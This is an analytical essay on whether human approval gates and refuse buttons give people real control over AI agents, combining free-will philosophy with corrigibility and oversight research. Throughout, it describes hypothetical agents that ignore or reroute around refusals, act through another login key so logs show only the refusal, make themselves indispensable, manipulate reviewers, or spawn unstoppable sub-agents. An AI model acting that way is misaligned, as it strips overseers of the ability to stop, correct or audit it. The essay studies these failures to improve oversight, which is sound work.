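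The measure captures what the person adds to the machine's contribution, which may be less than they would add if the machine went wrong. A reviewer who studies every request and nearly always agrees with an accurate filter has the same low share as one who copies the filter and occasionally clicks the wrong button. Conversely, if there is no filter and the agent presents every request in the same way, all the variation in the outcome comes from the reviewer, so B and C each have a share of 1, although C chooses at random. A's share is undefined because the outcome never varies.

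### Which variable would one adjust?

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) uses a related idea, the control variable, which is a variable whose changes lead to systematic changes in some outcome. A person's intention to vote "yes" is a control variable for raising their arm, but the exact state of their neurons is not, because it is too fine-grained to vary regularly with the action.

List asks whether an AI system can control its own actions, but the test applies equally well to the person approving them. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action only if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Reviewer B's judgement that a request is acceptable roughly meets both conditions. Reviewer A's judgement fails the first, because A would have approved the request even if A had judged it unacceptable.

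Convincing A that customer data is valuable would not change which databases the agent deletes at A's company, but changing the agent's instructions would. On List's account, an AI system's own goals can be control variables for what it does, provided they explain its actions better than its low-level workings do. If so, the agent controls which databases it deletes, and A's click, though necessary for every deletion, does not help to select them.

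### Is the power to stop an agent trivial?

Another way to measure a person's influence is to look at where a system uses their answers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model such systems as oracle machines in which the oracle is a person. In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is a program that sometimes sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with whatever answer comes back.

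A question to the person is a *real query* if the program could take different branches after it and could still produce more than one output. The second requirement excludes programs in which every branch leads to the same result. The person can always stop the program, but a program that stops has no output, and stopping does not count towards the number of possible outputs. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner:

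- *Trivial monitoring:* the program asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. The planner shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores.
- *Endpoint action:* the program asks one real query, and the answer is the output. The driver picks one of several routes.
- *Involved interaction:* the program asks more than one real query, with no fixed limit. The driver says they want to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when they are travelling, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming with them. It may end up suggesting a train.

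On this scheme, an administrator who can only approve a deletion or end the run is a trivial monitor. That is accurate in that the administrator has no part in working out what to delete. But an approval gate is usually meant to prevent some actions, so "no deletion" is the outcome that matters most. If we count that outcome, the simplest gate involves a real query, worth 1 bit if the agent obeys. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that stopping a system may be a crucial safety role.

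In one of their own examples, they class the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 as a trivial monitor, because the driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the car's decisions. Yet braking in time might have saved the pedestrian's life. The arrangement was weak because this power was hard to use. The driver had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, and the car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

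The exclusion also has an odd result when the agent responds to a refusal by trying something else, as happens at many gates. In the rerouting case, a yes leads to a deletion through the gate and a no leads to a move to the temporary disk. If these count as different outputs, the administrator answers a real query even though the database is lost either way, while an administrator whose refusal ends the run and saves the database does not.

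More real queries give a person more chances to correct mistakes and apply their own values, which is why Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. They add that such interaction makes the system's behaviour harder to predict, and that a program may ask a person an important question and then ignore the answer. The number of options can also be misleading. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are computationally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, though a person could manage only the questions.

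## Can a person control an action they could not have prevented?

Many philosophers of free will deny that controlling an action requires the power to avoid it. On their view, an administrator who approves the deletion of a database may control that deletion even if refusing would not have saved the database, because a standby system would have deleted it anyway. The debate over this claim has shaped two accounts of human control over machines.

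### An intervener who never intervenes

Harry Frankfurt's example of the neuroscientist who stands ready to take control of Jones is part of an argument against the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Moya (2017) gives a version in *Free Will and Open Alternatives*. A student, Frank, hates another student, Furt, and decides to lie to him about the time of an exam. The neuroscientist, Black, has put a device in Frank's brain and would have used it to make him decide to lie if he had been about to decide not to. Frank does not know this, and Black never has to step in.

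Frank could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems to have lied freely and to deserve blame. Sartorio (2018) gives Frankfurt's reason, which is that it seems wrong to excuse someone by pointing to a factor that does not help explain why they acted. Black's presence does not help explain why Frank lied.

The case has the structure of preemption. Beckers models a version in which Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. With SD for Smith's death, JP for the poisoning, JS for the shooting and BM for the manipulation, the equations are:

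SD = JP ∨ JS

JS = BM

BM = ¬JP

The poisoning is a cause of the death under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition and under the NESS test, with or without Beckers's counterfactual condition. Beckers finds nothing problematic in the causal structure and calls this a standard case of early preemption, because Jones's act keeps the backup from starting.

That conclusion may be premature. Without a variable for whether Black is ready, the equations describe a switch, as in the rerouting case. Adding such a variable, B, so that BM = B ∧ ¬JP, gives a model of preemption instead. The dispute over whether to treat a backup as a variable or as part of the background therefore applies to Frankfurt's case too.

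Frank's case also differs from most approval gates in that he could not even have decided against lying, because Black would have changed his decision. An administrator can refuse to approve an action, but the refusal achieves nothing if a nightly job will carry it out anyway.

### Regulative and guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control includes the power to make things go differently. Guidance control requires only that the right kind of process actually produced the action. Frank has guidance control over his lie but not regulative control, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility.

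Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that the first of two conditions for guidance control is that the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons. If there were strong reasons to act differently, the process would recognise them and lead to a different action in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. People with severe agoraphobia may fail this condition, because they may see that they ought to go outside to help someone and still be unable to do it.

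To apply the condition, we hold the person's actual way of deciding fixed and vary the reasons. It does not matter that Black would have stepped in, because Frank would then have decided by a different process. Frank also does not need the power to bring about the situations we imagine, because we use them only to find out what his actual way of deciding is like.

The second condition is that the process must be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. This excludes people acting under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion, but not someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, since they chose the method and are still open to blame for the result. Reviewer C, who refuses requests at random, may therefore meet the second condition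 while failing the first.

Suppose a careful administrator reads each request and would refuse one that named data the company needed, but the nightly job would delete the database even if they refused. They have regulative control over their approval, because nobody will change their answer, but not over the loss of the database. They still seem to have guidance control over the actual deletion. It resulted from a process that began with their reading the request and ended with their releasing the command, and a good reason to keep the data would have stopped that process. In the rubber-stamp case, the administrator could save the database by refusing, but no reason would lead them to refuse.

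Guidance control fits failures to act less well. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, an essay that takes its cases from Fischer and Ravizza, describes John, who sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to help. The child drowns one second later, so John could not have saved it. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child. An administrator who lets a veto period run out, not knowing that the veto button is disconnected, is in John's position, while one who approves a request at a gate with a ready backup is more like Frank.

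This could make the difference between a gate and a veto more important than it looks, but the line between acting and failing to act is not always clear. In *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*, Cyr imagines that someone asks the witnesses of a crime to raise an arm, and one holds perfectly still. Holding still is both something the witness does and a failure to raise an arm.

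### Acting on reasons that are absent

Carolina Sartorio's 2016 book *Causation and Free Will* develops Frankfurt's idea into the theory that freedom depends only on an action's actual causes. Two actions with the same relevant causes are equally free, whatever else might have happened.

The difficulty is that responding to reasons seems to depend on what a person would do in other possible situations. Sartorio answers that people act partly because certain reasons are absent. In an example from *Causation and Free Will*, described in Franklin's (2016) review, Frank shoots Furt but would not have done so if Furt had had five children. The absence of that reason is then one of the causes of the shooting. On this view, someone responds to reasons if the absence of a wide enough range of reasons against the action helped to cause it.

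This works well for the careful and the rubber-stamping administrators. Both may approve the same request and give the same reason, that it will cut storage costs. But the careful one also approves because the request doesn't name a live database and because no court has ordered the company to keep the data. Neither absence is a cause of the rubber-stamper's approval.

In *Free will, causation, and absence*, Clarke (2018) doubts that absent reasons are still causes when an intervener is ready to force the action. On the usual accounts, the absence of something causes an event only if its presence would have prevented the event. If Frank had learned that Furt had five children, the neuroscientist would have made him shoot anyway. Sartorio requires a cause to make a difference, meaning that its absence would not have caused the same effect. Clarke replies that meeting this requirement shows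 only that the absent reason might be a cause.

Sartorio (2018) offers two possible answers in *Replies to critics*. One draws on the philosopher Phil Dowe's account of a father who fails to warn a speeding driver, who hits his child. If the first car had stopped, a second car would have hit the child. The father's silence still contributed to the accident, because a warning would have interrupted the process that actually led to it. In the same way, knowing about the children would have interrupted Frank's deliberation. Sartorio is not sure that this account is right.

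Her other suggestion is that choices differ from events outside the person. A driver moves off at a green light partly because there are no sirens. This still seems true if a neuroscientist would otherwise have forced the same choice. But suppose the driver misses a turning and is late for work, and the road beyond the turning was closed. Missing the turning did not make the driver late. Similarly, at a gate with a nightly job behind it, the absence of a court order would have helped to cause the approval but not the loss of the database. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that the administrator controlled the approval.

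Clarke also argues that some of our sensitivity to reasons is not reflected in the action's actual causes. A careless person, for example, may be able to notice a reason but fail to. Sartorio answers that such an ability must be reflected in those causes. If I step on your foot and would have done so even if you had shouted and a sign had been flashing, it is hard to believe that I was able to notice. On this view, an administrator who approves from habit but would stop at a startling request approves partly because nothing startling is there, unlike the administrator in the rubber-stamp case.

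Whittle (2018), in *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom*, questions whether Sartorio's theory is really about actual causes, because the only evidence that an absent reason caused Frank's act is that he would have acted differently if he had known of it. Sartorio accepts that facts about what would have happened may help determine what caused what, but says they matter to freedom only for that reason. Whoever is right, an auditor who wants to know whether an administrator approved a request because it was harmless must still find out how the administrator would have answered a harmful one.

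### Does the backup turn the choice into a switch?

Sartorio also has to explain why some backups seem to remove responsibility. In a pair of cases that Moya traces to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, Ryder is on a runaway horse he can steer but not stop. He hates Romans, so he takes the road he thinks is the only one to Rome, and the horse injures some Romans. If he is right about the road, he is responsible for the injuries. If all the roads lead to Rome, many people would say he is responsible for trying to hurt Romans but not for the injuries.

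Sartorio's explanation is that in the second case his steering did not cause the injuries but only determined the route to them. Moya finds this hard to accept because the same continuous series of events leads from the steering to the injuries in both cases.

If Ryder's steering is only a switch, Frank's decision may be one too. Sartorio distinguishes them with her requirement on causes, which resembles Beckers and Vennekens's asymmetry principle. She argues that if Frank had not decided to shoot Furt, his not deciding would have threatened the shooting, and the neuroscientist would have had to remove that threat. His not deciding would therefore not have caused the shooting, so his actual decision can be a cause.

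Franklin objects that not deciding does not threaten the outcome when a fail-safe is already in place. Not deciding would trigger the neuroscientist's device and so cause the shooting, much as lighting a bomb's fuse causes the explosion. Whittle makes the objection harder to avoid by supposing that Frank is weak-willed. If he decides to shoot, the device switches off and he may lose his nerve, but if he does not decide, the device makes the shooting certain. Deciding therefore makes the death less likely, so it is hard to say that not deciding would have threatened the outcome. An administrator likewise makes a deletion less likely by approving it when approval takes the job away from a more reliable script.

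In another of Whittle's cases, Frank knows about the device. He wants Furt dead but also wants an excuse, so he watches a gripping film and waits for the device to take over. He seems responsible for the death whether he decides to kill or deliberately lets the device do it. An administrator might similarly leave a request unanswered because they want the data gone, know that the timer will trigger approval, and would rather not have their name in the log. Whittle traces the blame to the intention behind both options. Two administrators with the same intention can then be equally to blame, even if only one could have saved the database by refusing.

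### What a useless refusal can change

Moya argues that a person is responsible only if they had a morally relevant alternative, though the alternative need not be a different result. Suppose Frank lied when he had a sweet in his pocket that, unknown to him, would have made him too ill to remember the lie. He could have eaten the sweet, but that is not why he is to blame for lying.

In another of van Inwagen's cases, someone sees a robbery and decides, out of fear and laziness, not to call the police, without knowing that the phone lines are down. Moya adds that the witness could not even have decided to call, because any serious attempt would have brought on irresistible fear. Moya's principle is that people who do their reasonable best are not to blame for failing to do better, but this witness did not do their reasonable best, because they could still have tried to overcome the fear.

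An administrator who can't prevent a deletion still has the alternative of refusing to approve it. If they think the deletion is wrong, refusing would be reasonable, and it would be unfair to blame them when the nightly job deleted the database anyway. Moya would add that a loss has a different significance when it goes against someone's decision than when it carries the decision out. This explains how a useless refusal can affect blame. But it gives the administrator no control over whether the data survives, because the database is lost either way.

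Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a weaker requirement, that the person could have acted otherwise on *some* occasion. That occasion may come long before the approval, for instance when an administrator agrees to supervise an agent without checking that the refuse button works.

### Following orders and following reasons

Autonomous weapons raise similar questions about the commanders who deploy them. One proposal, robust tracking control, is modeled on regulative control. Roughly, a commander has robust tracking control over an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they did not. This condition is sufficient for control but not necessary, so a commander who does not meet it might have some other kind of control.

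The administrator with the nightly job fails this condition, because the database would be lost even if they withheld approval. Each of two approvers also fails it if either approval is enough. Overdetermination is a well-known problem for definitions of this form. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for control, failing it leaves open whether these people have control. The condition is also strict. An administrator fails it if "all similar situations" include the one time in a hundred that the agent ignores a refusal.

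The administrator in the rubber-stamp case meets the condition because it covers only the link from their decision to the result. It includes nothing about the content of the order or how the request leads to the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from guidance control instead. They deny that being in the loop, or even making a substantial causal contribution through one's intentional actions, is enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have it. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

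*Tracking* means that the whole system, including the human operators and interfaces as well as the machine, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system must represent the relevant facts correctly and change its behaviour when those facts or the relevant people's reasons change. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that gave the right answers when distinguishing wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by tracking the wrong property, the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. An agent that chooses which databases to delete by looking for "old" in their names would have the same fault, even if only unused databases have had such names so far.

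*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that their agent works around refusals but think safety is the customer's job, while the administrator accepts responsibility but believes that refusals work. Neither the engineers nor the administrator meet both requirements, so the system is not under meaningful human control, even if someone approves every deletion.

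The condition also covers earlier failures. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink. Operators likewise have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unreasonably hard. Before relying on the refuse button, an administrator could ask what happens after a refusal, and the vendor should make it possible to find out.

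The two accounts give different results for the two administrators:

| | Careful approval, nightly job ready | Unread approval, no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Robust tracking control by the administrator | Not met | Met |
| Tracking | Met only if the job also responds to the relevant reasons | Met only if something other than the administrator responds to them |
| Tracing | Met if someone understands the job and accepts responsibility for it | Met if someone understands that nobody reads the requests and accepts responsibility for that |

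The first account defines control by what one person's order would change, and the second by whether the whole system responds to people. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons the system responds to may belong to designers, managers or lawmakers rather than the operator. If the nightly job skips any database that a court has ordered the company to keep, it may track the company's reasons very well, even though the administrator cannot stop it. An agent that proposes only suitable deletions might also track those reasons, even if the administrator's rubber stamp adds nothing. Both cases could involve meaningful human control even though the administrator has none. The second account is therefore useful for judging whether people control the system, but a company cannot cite that kind of control as evidence that its approval gate works.

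Tracking also has a problem when the reasons do not settle what to do. Suppose storage costs and customers' privacy favour deleting a database, its possible future use favours keeping it, and neither side is clearly stronger. The administrator decides to keep it, and the agent deletes it anyway. The reasons do not rule out the deletion, yet the agent has overridden the person whose decision was supposed to settle the matter. To avoid this result, we would have to count the person's decision as a reason that the system must follow. That would bring back part of what robust tracking control requires, because the action would have to depend on the person's answer.

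### From one's own acts to another agent's

Fischer and Ravizza mainly studied how a single person's mind leads to that person's actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. They draw on philosophers who argue that human minds extend into the tools people use. Treating a machine this way is plausible for a weapon or a car that does what its user intends, but less so for an agent that might work around its user's refusals, because a person's own way of deciding does not usually include something that resists the decision.

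Frankfurt argues that we should ignore Black because his presence does not help explain why Frank lied. That is reasonable when Frank offers Black's presence as an excuse, but a company that installs a gate wants to know what would happen after a refusal, so the backup matters.

Whittle discusses a version of Frankfurt's case in which the device is inside Frank and counts as part of him. His ordinary way of deciding still responds to reasons, but Frank as a whole does not, because the device would take over if he were about to decide otherwise. Whether he seems to be in control depends on whether we assess that process or the whole person. The same applies when an administrator approves a deletion by an agent that would ignore any refusal. The process from careful reading to approval to deletion responds to reasons, but the system as a whole would delete the database whatever the administrator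 learned. When the purpose is to control the agent, we should assess the whole system.

A theory of responsibility can reasonably ignore this, because people may be responsible for things they could not have prevented. In Beckers's example, two assassins may each be responsible even though each is certain that the other will shoot. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the sum of two amounts. The first is how much the act raised the probability of the outcome, by the person's own estimate. The second is how much the act raised the probability that the person would be a cause of the outcome, multiplied by a weight α.

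Suppose an administrator approves a deletion when the nightly job is certain to run. If they believe that refusing would save the database, their degree of responsibility under the formula is 1 + α, because they think both depend entirely on their approval. If they know about the job, the first amount is 0 and their degree is α. Learning about the job therefore reduces their responsibility, even though they cannot save the database either way. We cannot use the formula to determine whether they have control, which Beckers's account assumes.

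## Is control something that happened or a power the person holds?

So far we have mostly asked what part the approval played in a given action. We could instead ask what the administrator can do about any request that arrives, whether or not they ever do it. On this view, control is a standing power, like a driver's power to brake on an empty road, so asking whether one approval caused one deletion is the wrong way to find out who is in control.

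A person can have a refuse button without having this power. The political theorist Peter Morriss used the term "vehicle fallacy" for reducing a power to the resources that provide it. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, replies that there is no fallacy if we measure the resources in relation to their surroundings. For a refuse button, the surroundings include every other route the agent could take.

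### What a refusal would achieve

The effect of refusal measures this power:

effect of refusal = P(E=1 | do(H=1)) − P(E=1 | do(H=0))

Here E=1 means the action is carried out, by any route. If an approved action always runs, the effect is 1 for an agent that obeys every refusal, 0.7 for one that ignores 30% of them and 0 for one that ignores them all.

Political theorists have a similar measure. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes how Brian Barry separated luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, from decisiveness, how much trying increases that probability. Suppose an administrator wants to save a database, and refusing a deletion counts as trying while approving it does not. If approved deletions fail 40% of the time and refused ones never run, the administrator's luck is 0.4 and their decisiveness is 0.6, which equals the effect of refusal. For Barry,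 people have more power the more opposition they can overcome.

The average effect of refusal can hide cases in which the administrator has no power. An effect of 0.7 might mean that every refusal has a 30% chance of failing, or that the agent obeys every refusal except those about backups, which make up 30% of requests. In the second case, the administrator has no power over backups. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines how an agent should respond to a shutdown request relative to specified circumstances, and the effect of refusal should be defined the same way.

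### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, this approach grew out of work on corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that an AI system should accept correction and not deceive or manipulate the people who correct it. Carey and Everitt formally defined a variant of this idea in *Human Control* (2023). Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when they do.

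In their model, the agent makes a decision, the person answers, the agent decides how to respond, and the system either stops or continues. A final variable, U, measures how well things turn out for the person, with 0 as a neutral level. The agent's decision to stop is separate from the system actually stopping, because the agent may already have set other agents to work that it cannot call back.

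Carey and Everitt write H=0 for a request to shut down. If we read this as a refusal at an approval gate, and shutdown as the action not happening, their three conditions become:

- *Obedience:* P(E=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. A refusal always stops the action.
- *Vigilance:* the person refuses whenever, given what they can see, they should expect the action to leave them worse off than stopping it would. They may also refuse more often than this.
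- *Caution:* the expected value of U is at least 0 if the action is stopped.

A cautious agent avoids making itself indispensable. Suppose a less cautious one moves half a database to a new server and then asks permission to move the rest. Refusing would leave the records split between two servers, so even a vigilant administrator might have to approve.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the person can expect to end up no worse off than the neutral level of 0. Whenever the action looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person refuses and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour is expected to be at least as good as stopping. The person can therefore expect to do at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than 0.

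An invented example shows what each part contributes. In it, 90% of an agent's proposals are safe and each brings a gain of 1, while the other 10% are harmful and each brings a loss of 20. Stopping a proposal is worth 0.

| Reviewer | Refusals the agent ignores | Effect of refusal | Expected benefit per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the harmful proposals | 0% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Refuses only the harmful proposals | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
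| Refuses only the harmful proposals | 100% | 0 | −1.1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 1 | −1.1 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 1 | 0 |

A careful reviewer whose refusals never work does as badly as a careless one whose refusals would always work. The reviewer whose refusals fail 30% of the time still benefits overall, so the three conditions are sufficient for benefit but not necessary. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves more generally that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. The agent it proposes ranks waiting for the person's answer above everything else, but the proof that the agent benefits the person still has to assume vigilance and caution.

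Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the person overseeing it is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant. An agent that obeys perfectly but wears out its reviewer with requests would fail Carey and Everitt's test. Their definition still leaves room for manipulation. They imagine an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person need not stop it, because the good outweighs the harm.

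The definitions are also hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. As Carey and Everitt point out, anyone who could fully specify this could build an agent to pursue it. Obedience doesn't have this problem, although someone must still decide what counts as stopping. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network, for example, could be dangerous.

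### When nobody refuses

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, which requires only that the agent never ignores a refusal that someone actually gives:

P(H=0 and E=1) = 0

If nobody ever refuses, refusal (H=0) has probability 0, so the condition holds whatever the agent would have done after a refusal. A log with 10,000 approvals and no refusals is therefore consistent with refusal always stopping the action (an effect of 1) or never stopping it (an effect of 0).

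The weaker condition is enough for the benefit result, because the proof uses only refusals that a vigilant person would actually give. If every proposal is harmless, the person benefits even from an agent that would ignore a refusal. So a company could correctly report that its agent has been beneficial and has never disobeyed, and still have no power to stop it.

The difference also matters when designing agents. One method, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a compensating reward so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. The agent plans as if no shutdown request will come and may create other agents that nobody can stop. Carey and Everitt show only that this method achieves the weaker kind of obedience, even under favourable assumptions. Another method, *causal indifference*, makes the agent prepare for both do(H=1) and do(H=0), and achieves full obedience under suitable assumptions.

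### What if the person changed their mind?

Carey and Everitt suggest testing whether someone is in control by asking whether the agent would still obey if the person changed their mind. They develop this into a property called *non-obstruction*, which they credit to the AI researcher Alexander Turner. We imagine that the person has different values and answers requests accordingly. The agent is non-obstructive if, for each change in values we consider, the person can expect to do at least as well as if the agent had stopped.

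They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that keeps the person vigilant. To see why non-obstruction implies obedience, suppose the agent would ignore a refusal in even one situation. We can then imagine a person who refuses there and loses so much from being ignored that they would have been better off if the agent had stopped.

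Carey and Everitt require obedience with probability 1 because the loss they imagine has no upper limit. An agent that ignores one refusal in a million therefore fails. A company that knows roughly how much it could lose may reasonably accept an effect of refusal slightly below 1. Non-obstruction also does not require caution, so an agent can satisfy it by making itself indispensable.

### Control or only agreement?

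An agent might do what the person wants without being told. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever the person, given what the person can see, should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. Every agent that meets the obedience, vigilance and caution conditions is shutdown aligned. An agent that is both shutdown aligned and cautious benefits the person, even if the person never answers correctly.

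One of their examples is an agent that manipulates the person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. At a gate, this agent might word its requests so that the administrator refuses the safe ones and approves the harmful ones, and then run only the refused ones. Every outcome would be what the administrator wanted, but the effect of refusal would be −1. If the administrator came to care mainly about being obeyed, this agent would be worse than one that had stopped.

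Such an agent needs to know what the person wants. Carey and Everitt consider an agent that is uncertain enough about this, can reliably stop, is cautious and doesn't stop indiscriminately. They show that it can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the person vigilant and obeying their actual refusals. But an agent with a good model of its user may have a reason to disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that when people are not perfectly rational, obeying them can conflict with giving them what they value. An agent that correctly overrode a reviewer's mistaken refusals would produce better results but leave the reviewer with less control.

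Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) offers a way to tell control from agreement. It defends the economist Amartya Sen's view that people can have control without making a choice themselves, as when doctors respect an unconscious patient's wish to avoid a treatment. But the outcome must match the person's preference *because* it is their preference. Pettit adds that the person must get what they prefer whichever option that is, and that this must not depend on someone else's favour.

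To explain the requirement about favour, Pettit imagines a ruler who spends his oil wealth on food, schools and hospitals for his poor subjects. They can choose whether to use these services, but only because he allows it. Pettit denies that this gives them the kind of freedom Sen has in mind, however likely the ruler is to stay generous. An agent that can bypass the gate but chooses to respect refusals is in the ruler's position. The effect of refusal may be 1, but it depends on the agent's goodwill. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop, so regulation should rely on gates, permissions and other layers that do not need its cooperation.

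Agreement can still be a sign of power. Dowding says groups have "systematic luck" when they regularly get what they want without acting, as business owners do when politicians protect their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone cannot explain such regular agreement, and that politicians respond to what businesses could do to them. Similarly, if an agent follows the administrator's wishes because the company would otherwise replace it, the company has what Pettit calls virtual control, which it lacks if the agent merely happens to share those wishes.

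### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues also treat oversight as something a person is in a position to do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that someone overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have:

- *Causal power:* they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access:* they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
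- *Self-control:* they can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions:* they want to do the job properly.

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the person influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for fun. A refuse button is a pseudo-option if the agent works around every refusal.

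The effect of refusal doesn't account for self-control, because the intervention do(H=0) supplies a refusal whether or not the person was able to give one. Someone too tired to follow what is on the screen may have a working button and still be unable to use it properly. Sterz and colleagues say that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, which makes the oversight ineffective.

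Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use these conditions to consider what reviewers need from their screens. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are also enough for moral responsibility. A rubber-stamping administrator who could read and refuse requests but doesn't care to is therefore morally responsible but not effective. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the risk.

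### The power view and the four variants

The effect of refusal depends on whether we ask about the agent or the database:

| Case | Effect on whether the agent destroys the database | Effect on whether the database is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly job as backup | 1 | 0 |
| Double authorisation, rule certain to approve | 0 | 0 |
| Rerouting after every refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Rubber stamp | 1 | 1 |

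In the nightly job case, Carey and Everitt's obedience condition holds because the job is not part of the agent. But the caution condition fails if "neutral" means that the company still has its data, since the database is lost even when the agent stops.

In all four cases, the effect of refusal matches the practical difference a refusal would make, and we don't have to decide which facts to hold fixed. Robust tracking control, the account based on what a commander's order would change, gives similar results but does not allow for degrees.

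In the rubber-stamp case, the administrator gets the highest possible score even though their sensitivity of sign-off is 0 and they fail the vigilance condition as soon as a harmful request arrives.

### Does an unused power amount to control?

One objection to the power view is that an unused power explains nothing that happened. If a customer asks why their data disappeared, the explanation is that the agent proposed the deletion and the administrator approved it, not that the administrator could have refused.

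Pettit has a partial answer, which Hindriks (2021) describes in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*. A ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts do not push the ball, but they explain why it would have stayed on course if something had knocked it. Similarly, a careful administrator's power to refuse explains why the agent's deletions would stay harmless even if its proposals got worse, though it doesn't explain why a harmless deletion happened.

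Hindriks doubts that the causes Pettit places on standby are inactive. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who starts to think about self-interest only when the club raises its fees. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before joining, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. A reviewer's power to refuse may also be at work earlier than it seems. If developers train an agent on past refusals, it may stop proposing the kinds of deletion that reviewers used to reject. The reviewers' power has then affected what happened, even if they now approve everything they see.

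A power is harder to defend as control if the person holding it would never use it. An administrator who would approve anything does not keep an agent's actions harmless, just as posts that fall over at the first touch do not keep a ball on course. Yet the effect of refusal is still 1, because do(H=0) sets the decision to refusal even though this administrator would never refuse.

A defender of the power view might reply that the power belongs to the job rather than the person doing it, since the company could appoint a careful administrator whose refusals would work at once. This is an advantage over a gate where refusals do nothing. But it means only that the company could have control, not that the present administrator has any.

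However, a power can count even if the person has never used it. An administrator who reads every request may never have had a reason to refuse one. Their power counts if they would refuse a request given a good reason, and this too is a matter of degree. Someone who would refuse only a request to delete all the company's data is not quite a rubber stamp, but they have almost no control over which individual databases the agent deletes.

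## How can one find out whether an approval gate gives control?

To find out whether its approval gate works, a company has to measure the effect of refusal, which depends on the agent and the software, and the sensitivity of sign-off, which depends on the reviewer. A list of approved actions isn't enough to measure either. The company also has to refuse some requests, deliberately break parts of the gate and show its reviewers some bad proposals.

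### What a log leaves out

A log of approved actions has no data on P(E=1 | do(H=0)), the half of the effect of refusal that concerns refusals.

Logged refusals are limited evidence of control because reviewers choose which requests to refuse. Suppose reviewers refused 50 requests last year and none of the 50 actions happened. They may have refused mostly vague requests that the agent had little reason to pursue. If they had refused the requests they actually approved, the agent might have persisted. The log gives P(E=1 | H=0), the frequency of the action among requests that reviewers chose to refuse, which can differ from the frequency if an intervention set the decision to refusal.

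The log may also miss the action itself. If the harness records only commands that pass through the gate, and an agent is refused but then acts using another login key, the log will show only the refusal. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns of a related survivorship bias, in which a record built only from executed actions omits the proposals that people rejected or abandoned.

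Sometimes a log does not show whether a person answered. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, read 121 archived documents about four coding agents, including manuals, platform controls and terms of service. One of the agents, Cursor, comes with a product whose classifier can approve a proposed code change without a person if the risk is below a threshold the user has set. The recorded approval is the same whether a person or the classifier made the judgement. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but nobody can check from the record whether the user did.

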